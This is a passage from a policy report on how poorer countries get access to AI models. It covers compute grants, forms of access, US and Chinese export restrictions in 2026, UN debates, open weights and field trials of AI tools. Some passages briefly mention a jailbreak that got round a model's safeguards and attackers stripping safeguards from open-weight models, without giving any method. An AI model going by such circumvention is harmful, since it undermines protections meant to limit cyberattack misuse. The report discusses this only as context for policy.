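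Trained people may leave for jobs abroad. AI makes this worse because, as UNCTAD notes, some workers can now join the global labour market online without moving. A ministry would therefore do better to train four or five people at one institution, and pay part of their salaries for several years, than to fund a course for one gifted engineer. The institution would then keep the knowledge when one of them leaves. The CTCN's work with the University of Bangui in the Central African Republic is a modest precedent, since students there learn to design and make solar cookers at an institution that will go on teaching.

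Salary supplements are expensive. Two engineers at USD 40,000 a year for three years cost USD 240,000, almost as much as a whole pilot. A ministry may also find it awkward when foreign money pays its AI staff several times what their colleagues earn, and the salaries will fall when the grant ends. Some of the people who leave will also be useful later, as the engineers who returned to China to start solar companies were. These are reasons to keep the supplements moderate, but not to spend everything on chips, because a pilot without an engineer leaves the country with a model that nobody can repair.

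**Follow-up on use.** The CTCN and the climate funds know little about what happened after their projects closed. Compute schemes can track use more easily, because the software that assigns jobs to chips can record every hour. Each scheme could publish the hours it allocated and the hours people used, then ask two years later whether each team's model is still running, who fixes it, and whether the team has adapted it. Five per cent of a USD 250,000 pilot budget would provide USD 12,500 for this. Stinckwich and colleagues go further and recommend tying renewed funding to regular reports on outcomes. Their evidence includes interviews and a survey of 37 people, so the recommendation is informed opinion rather than a tested result.

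If renewal of compute access depends on success, teams will choose safe projects and describe them too favorably. If it depends on hours used, they can run pointless jobs to use up their allocation. A scheme can avoid most of this by making renewal depend on an honest report, even of failure, and by having someone else check a sample of the reports. Small teams will still complain about the paperwork, so the form should be short.

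The most useful check would not require a form. A scheme with more good applicants than compute hours could hold a lottery among those its reviewers rated about equally, then compare winners and losers two years later to see what difference the hours made. Officials may find a lottery hard to defend to the losers, but when reviewers cannot tell the applications apart, any other way of choosing is also arbitrary.

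## Model access schemes

A model access scheme sets out who may use an AI model, in what form and on what terms. Using AI requires a model as well as chips, and most people get both through an app that runs on someone else's computers. Some schemes give access away, such as free subscriptions for students, and others restrict it, such as export controls. Both the United States and China introduced or proposed new restrictions in 2026.

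### Four forms of access

The energy ministry of the imaginary solar country wants its inverter-repair assistant to keep working even if its first supplier raises prices, retires the model, goes bankrupt or obeys an order from its own government to restrict access. The form of access the ministry chose determines what it would have left in each case.

| Form of access | What people can learn | What they can change | What they keep if the provider leaves |
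|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised chat product | How to ask good questions and spot bad answers | Little beyond saved instructions | Their habits and old conversations |
| Hosted access for developers | How to build and test software around a model | The software, the instructions and the documents the model consults | All of these, but no model |
| Licensed copy run by a national body | How to run a model, secure it and measure its quality | Whatever the contract allows | Usually a working copy until the licence ends, without updates |
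| Open weights | All of the above, and how to retrain the model | Anything | The model and every version they made from it |

A subsidised chat product is the quickest scheme to arrange, because someone only has to pay for accounts. From November 2025, for example, OpenAI offered Indian users a free year of a low-cost paid plan. A technician with an account can photograph a fault code and ask what it means. When the free year ends, the technician has to pay or go back to the basic version, and the ministry has not built anything of its own.

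With hosted access, the ministry's programmers write software that sends each question to the provider's computers and shows the answer in the local language. They can also store repair manuals for the software to search, so that it sends the right page with the question. Some providers will fine-tune a hosted model on a customer's examples, but the fine-tuned version stays on the provider's machines. If the provider leaves, the programmers can connect their software to another one fairly quickly, but they have to check the answers again because a different model makes different mistakes.

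A licensed copy of the model runs on computers in the country, perhaps at a national data centre or a telephone company. Questions about the power grid stay in the country, and the assistant still works when an undersea cable breaks. The staff who run it reach the level of *operate and repair*. But the model's owner can encrypt the parameters so that the staff cannot inspect them, forbid fine-tuning, or require the national body to delete its copy when the contract ends.

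Open weights give the ministry the most independence but the least support. Once it has downloaded the model, nobody can take it back. However, nobody has to answer its questions or warn it about flaws the developer finds later. A ministry with two programmers may therefore be better off with hosted access at first, provided it keeps its own copies of the manuals, the examples and a set of test questions.

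### Washington restricted hosted access

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes how quickly hosted access can end. The order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and covered even foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic in the United States. It led the company to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, but Anthropic kept its other models running.

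The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known software flaws, which the company found other public models could discover without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing the matter down, but the letter gave outsiders no information to check its account against.

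The controls ended on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). If the ministry's assistant had run on Fable 5 alone and received two million questions a month, about 1.3 million would have gone unanswered in those 19 days.

OpenAI's customers, by contrast, kept the services they already had, but everyone except about 20 partners had to wait for GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most powerful model. OpenAI released it to those partners on 26 June, and the US government had approved each of them individually, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. OpenAI planned a wider release within weeks and opposed permanent government previews, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6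 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the partners as a small set of US companies, so foreign ministries were probably not among them.

In June, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to voluntarily submit their strongest models for review. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, argues that the order made approval compulsory in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, agrees that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". It adds that the administration reportedly finalised the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders therefore cannot tell which models the framework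 covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A ministry that plans to depend on an American model needs to know both.

### Beijing restricted the models themselves

China's proposed rules would restrict copies of AI models that run abroad, but not hosted access. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. China would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26. The solar items include methods for making polysilicon, the purified silicon that Chinese firms once struggled to produce.

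China's proposed AI export controls would cover putting a restricted model on computers abroad, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would not cover access through websites, apps or developer interfaces, or anything already public through open releases or academic papers. China also promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that publishing a restricted model's weights would count as an export.

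*China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that China could restrict models with 2 trillion or more parameters and those with certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 is above the parameter threshold. Its weights are already public, so countries that have them should be able to keep using them, but its successor might need a licence.

The size limit would not restrict most of the models a poorer country is likely to run. A model with 2 trillion parameters needs at least 15 chips like those in the Korean project, while the ministry's assistant needs a model that fits on one. The test for world-leading capabilities is less predictable, because it could restrict a small model that is unusually good at something, and Chinese officials would decide which models meet it.

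Chinese companies have kept publishing models so far. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai released a model while the draft export controls were open for comment. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to a state media-affiliated account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). But the government may want tighter restrictions. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

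The United States would find it harder to restrict open weights. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, adds that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, so export controls work only at certain points, most clearly before publication.

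A country can reduce the risk of losing access by using both hosted American models and open Chinese ones, and American restrictions may push some countries to do so. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the risk consultancy Stratfor, warned in June that limits on American models could help Chinese competitors sell theirs abroad.

### What poorer countries asked for at the UN

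In September, between the American restrictions and the Chinese proposal, governments met at the United Nations in New York. According to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations had raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the main statements. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council on 23 September that his country took seriously calls to slow down the most advanced AI, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", meaning that a few countries or companies should not use a slowdown to control access to the technology.

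Dar had good reason to worry, because the American government had just decided customer by customer who could use OpenAI's newest model. Pakistanis had bought their solar panels without needing any foreign government's approval.

Other governments asked for more than access. Bangladesh's prime minister wanted technology transfer, training and affordable technology. The Democratic Republic of Congo's prime minister supported a proposed fund for building AI skills, and its foreign minister objected to developing countries being "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". On the five-level scale, she was asking for the levels above *use*. India insisted on each nation's right to develop its own models.

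Poorer countries disagreed about the risks. Pakistan accepted some slowdown, while Nigeria's vice president, delivering the president's statement, refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia". Finland and Norway launched a call, supported by 22 leaders, for testing before release and independent evaluation. Such testing need not exclude anyone, but it would become gatekeeping if only companies in a few rich countries could afford it or if the testers also decided who could buy the models.

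South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo linked AI to their minerals, such as cobalt. These minerals give them some bargaining power because hardware makers need them. Most poorer countries have nothing comparable, and an appeal to fairness does not oblige anyone to keep a model running. Secretary-General António Guterres compared AI with climate change and said developing nations should have an equal voice on both. Equal votes in the Green Climate Fund let poorer countries influence how the fund spent its money but not how much it received. An equal voice on AI rules could have the same limit. Nobody quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix's collection proposed rules for when a provider withdraws a model.

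### Open weights and the expired patent

When a patent expires, anyone may make the invention without paying its owner. Open weights are similar, because anyone can use the model without paying for each question. In both cases users must still pay for the other things they need, which for an AI team include chips, local data and people who can tell when the model is wrong.

Open weights differ from a patent, which describes a machine but does not supply one. They give a team a working model that it can run, copy and fine-tune immediately, but usually without a full description of how the developer trained it. The team therefore cannot necessarily make the next model. Open weights help a country much more at the levels of *operate and repair* and *adapt* than at *produce*.

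Anyone can use an expired patent without conditions, but a developer can publish model weights under a restrictive licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, gave people living in the European Union and companies based there no rights to the models that handle images. Other licences, such as DeepSeek's for its R1 model, allow almost any use. The ministry should read the licence before it builds on a model, because a successful assistant might later break a condition that did not matter for a pilot.

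Waiting for an open model to match a closed one takes far less time than waiting 20 years for a patent to expire. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024) that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. By October 2025, it put the average lag at about three months. In late 2026, the best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, are still some months behind.

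An average lag hides large differences between tasks. In the simulated network attack described earlier, for example, Kimi K3 succeeded far less often than the strongest closed models. A gap of a few months hardly matters for translating a repair manual, but it might matter a great deal for finding a flaw in a bank's software before a criminal does.

The lag may not stay short, because it depends on companies choosing to publish their models, whereas patents expire on a known date. Meta has already kept its newer model closed, and China may soon require a licence for the largest models.

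### Who uses AI and who gains

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimates that about one person in six worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The share was 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the richer "Global North" and 14.1 per cent in the "Global South". As with solar panels, a country can use AI heavily without producing it. The highest rates were 64 per cent in the United Arab Emirates and 61 per cent in Singapore, compared with 28 per cent in the United States, where most of the leading companies are based.

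Microsoft based these estimates on data from its own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. The adjustments matter most where few people own computers, so the figures for poor countries are the least certain. Microsoft, which sells a competing product, also estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. DeepSeek's chat service was free and its weights were open, which suggests that price strongly affects which models people in poorer countries choose.

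Usage figures do not show whether a tool leaves anyone better off, so researchers have run field trials that compare people who get the tool with similar people who do not.

The best-known early trial, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya. A randomly chosen group received a WhatsApp adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the others received a standard business guide. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on sales and profits. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15 per cent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 per cent worse.

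Strong and weak businesses asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose different suggestions and carried them out differently, as the theory of absorptive capacity would predict. A scheme that hands out accounts and counts users may therefore miss differences in how much users benefit. The split between strong and weak businesses is less certain than the overall result because it is based on smaller groups.

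*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, tested a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary students practised English with Microsoft Copilot under teachers' guidance. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with a randomly chosen control group, enough to move an average student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. Students at all levels benefited, though those who started with better marks gained more. The trial tested the chatbot, the extra lessons and the teachers' help together, so the gains may not be due to the chatbot alone.

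*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Turkey that measured how students performed after their access to AI ended. Nearly a thousand secondary students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints teachers had helped design instead of complete answers, or with neither. They then sat an exam without the tools.

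| Group | Practice, with the tool | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better than the control group | 17% worse |
| Tutor version with teachers' hints | 127% better | About the same |

If a scheme had looked only at practice scores, both versions would have seemed very successful. But neither improved what students could do on their own, and one left them worse off. Both versions used the same underlying model, so the difference came from the teachers' work on the tutor version.

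*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics of Penda Health, a Kenyan company. Some clinicians used a tool, also based on an OpenAI model, that checked their notes and warned them about possible mistakes. Penda had fitted the tool into its record system and encouraged clinicians to use it. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who used the tool. Their patients did not report significantly better recoveries, although the study was not designed to settle that. The independent review matters because OpenAI and Penda ran the study together and both wanted the tool to succeed.

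Only the three trials in which local people shaped the tool or taught others to use it showed clear benefits. Four trials are too few to prove that this was the reason. But the Kenyan owners with weak businesses had the same AI adviser as the strong ones, and they lacked somebody to help them judge its suggestions. All four trials used hosted American models, some of which are now several generations old. Newer models probably give better advice, but a struggling shopkeeper would still need the money and experience to act on it. None of the trials tested whether local staff could run or adapt a model without the provider.

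### Broad access and misuse

The risk of cyberattacks is the strongest argument for restricting access. China's commerce ministry named systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves as one reason for its proposals, and the American order in June seems to have had a similar motive. Safeguards on hosted models help, but Anthropic suspected that no developer could make them block every jailbreak. If a model's weights are open, an attacker can remove the safeguards.

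Restricting a model reduces risk only if attackers cannot get the same ability elsewhere. If Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same flaws, the June order stopped many legitimate users and few criminals. The case for restriction would be much stronger if the model could do something no public model could. The government may have known of such an ability, but it did not say so in its letter.

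Restriction can also weaken defence. A bank in Lagos faces attackers who can download open models, and a stronger model would help it find its weak points before they do. If only companies on an American list can use that model, the bank has only the same tools as the attackers. One remedy is to include foreign banks, hospitals and power companies among the early partners. Somebody would have to check them, and some would leak their access, but the provider of a hosted model can see how customers use it and cut off those who abuse it.

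For these reasons, temporary limits on the few strongest models are easier to defend than general limits on AI. A delay of several months gives companies time to repair the flaws that a new model finds, and it does not affect the inverter assistant, which does not need the newest model. A country in Pakistan's position could accept such a limit more easily if it had a published end date and applied equally to foreign and domestic customers.

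This compromise becomes weaker as open models improve. A dangerous ability that only the strongest closed model has today may be in a downloadable one next year. Delaying release gives countries time to repair their software, but those that cannot afford the repairs will not benefit. Poorer countries with old, unrepaired software could lose more than others from open release, although they also gain the most from free models. Paying to secure their hospitals and power grids would address that problem more directly than keeping translation models away from them.

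### Four remedies

The climate institutions suffered from unsteady support and poor follow-up, and several obvious remedies would also apply to model access. The June order is a good test of these remedies because it was sudden, came from a government and affected paying customers.

**Multi-year guarantees.** A provider's promise of five years of access at a fixed price would protect the ministry from price rises, which are a real danger when a free offer ends. It would not have helped in June, since a company has to obey its government whatever it has promised by contract. Even a government's signed promise can fail, as when the United Kingdom cut its contribution to the Green Climate Fund.

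A guarantee for one named model would also be a poor deal, because that model would be obsolete long before the fifth year. A better guarantee would set a minimum score on the ministry's own test questions and let the provider change the model. A donor could add a reserve that the ministry may spend with another supplier if access fails. For an assistant that costs USD 240,000 a year, a six-month reserve would be USD 120,000. But the money would sit unused in years when access doesn't fail, and donors dislike unspent balances.

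Providers regularly retire old models, and 90 days' notice before withdrawal would give the ministry time to test a replacement. Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice for its public models. Notice could not have prevented the June shutdown, because a government that considers a model dangerous will not wait 90 days.

A tested fallback is more useful in that situation. Anthropic's other models remained available, and a ministry that had already checked its assistant on one of them could have switched the same evening. Checking a second model takes a few days of staff time each quarter. The second model should come from another country or be an open model, in case a government cuts off a whole company.

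**Local hosting.** A model that runs in the user's own country does not depend on a foreign company's computers. If the copy is licensed, the contract can still end, and Chinese companies may soon need permission to install their largest models abroad. A local copy of an open-weight model avoids both problems.

Whether local hosting saves money depends on how many questions people ask. With four chips at USD 2.50 an hour and the one engineer from the pilot budget in the previous section, it costs USD 127,600 a year regardless of use. Hosted access at one cent a question costs the same at about 1.1 million questions a month. Below that volume, hosted access is cheaper. At two million questions a month, local hosting saves USD 112,400 a year. If chips cost USD 5 an hour, the break-even point rises to about 1.8 million questions a month.

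Most pilots will start well below these numbers, so local hosting from the first day would waste money and rely heavily on a single engineer. A ministry could instead use hosted access and keep an open model ready on a small machine for emergencies, though its answers would be slower or simpler.

Paid adaptation teams, each with a few people who speak the local language and know the subject, would write the test questions, collect repair records, correct bad answers and train users. The Turkish and Nigerian trials suggest that this work determines whether a tool helps or only appears to. The other remedies also depend on it, because a ministry without tests cannot know whether a fallback is good enough or whether a provider has kept its promise.

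Teams have weaknesses too. They cost money every year, their members may leave, and a provider that pays them could steer them towards its own tools. The donor should therefore pay the team through the ministry, and the ministry should own the tests and data in a form that works with any model. Although a team would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, it could have moved the assistant to another model within days and would know how to do so again.
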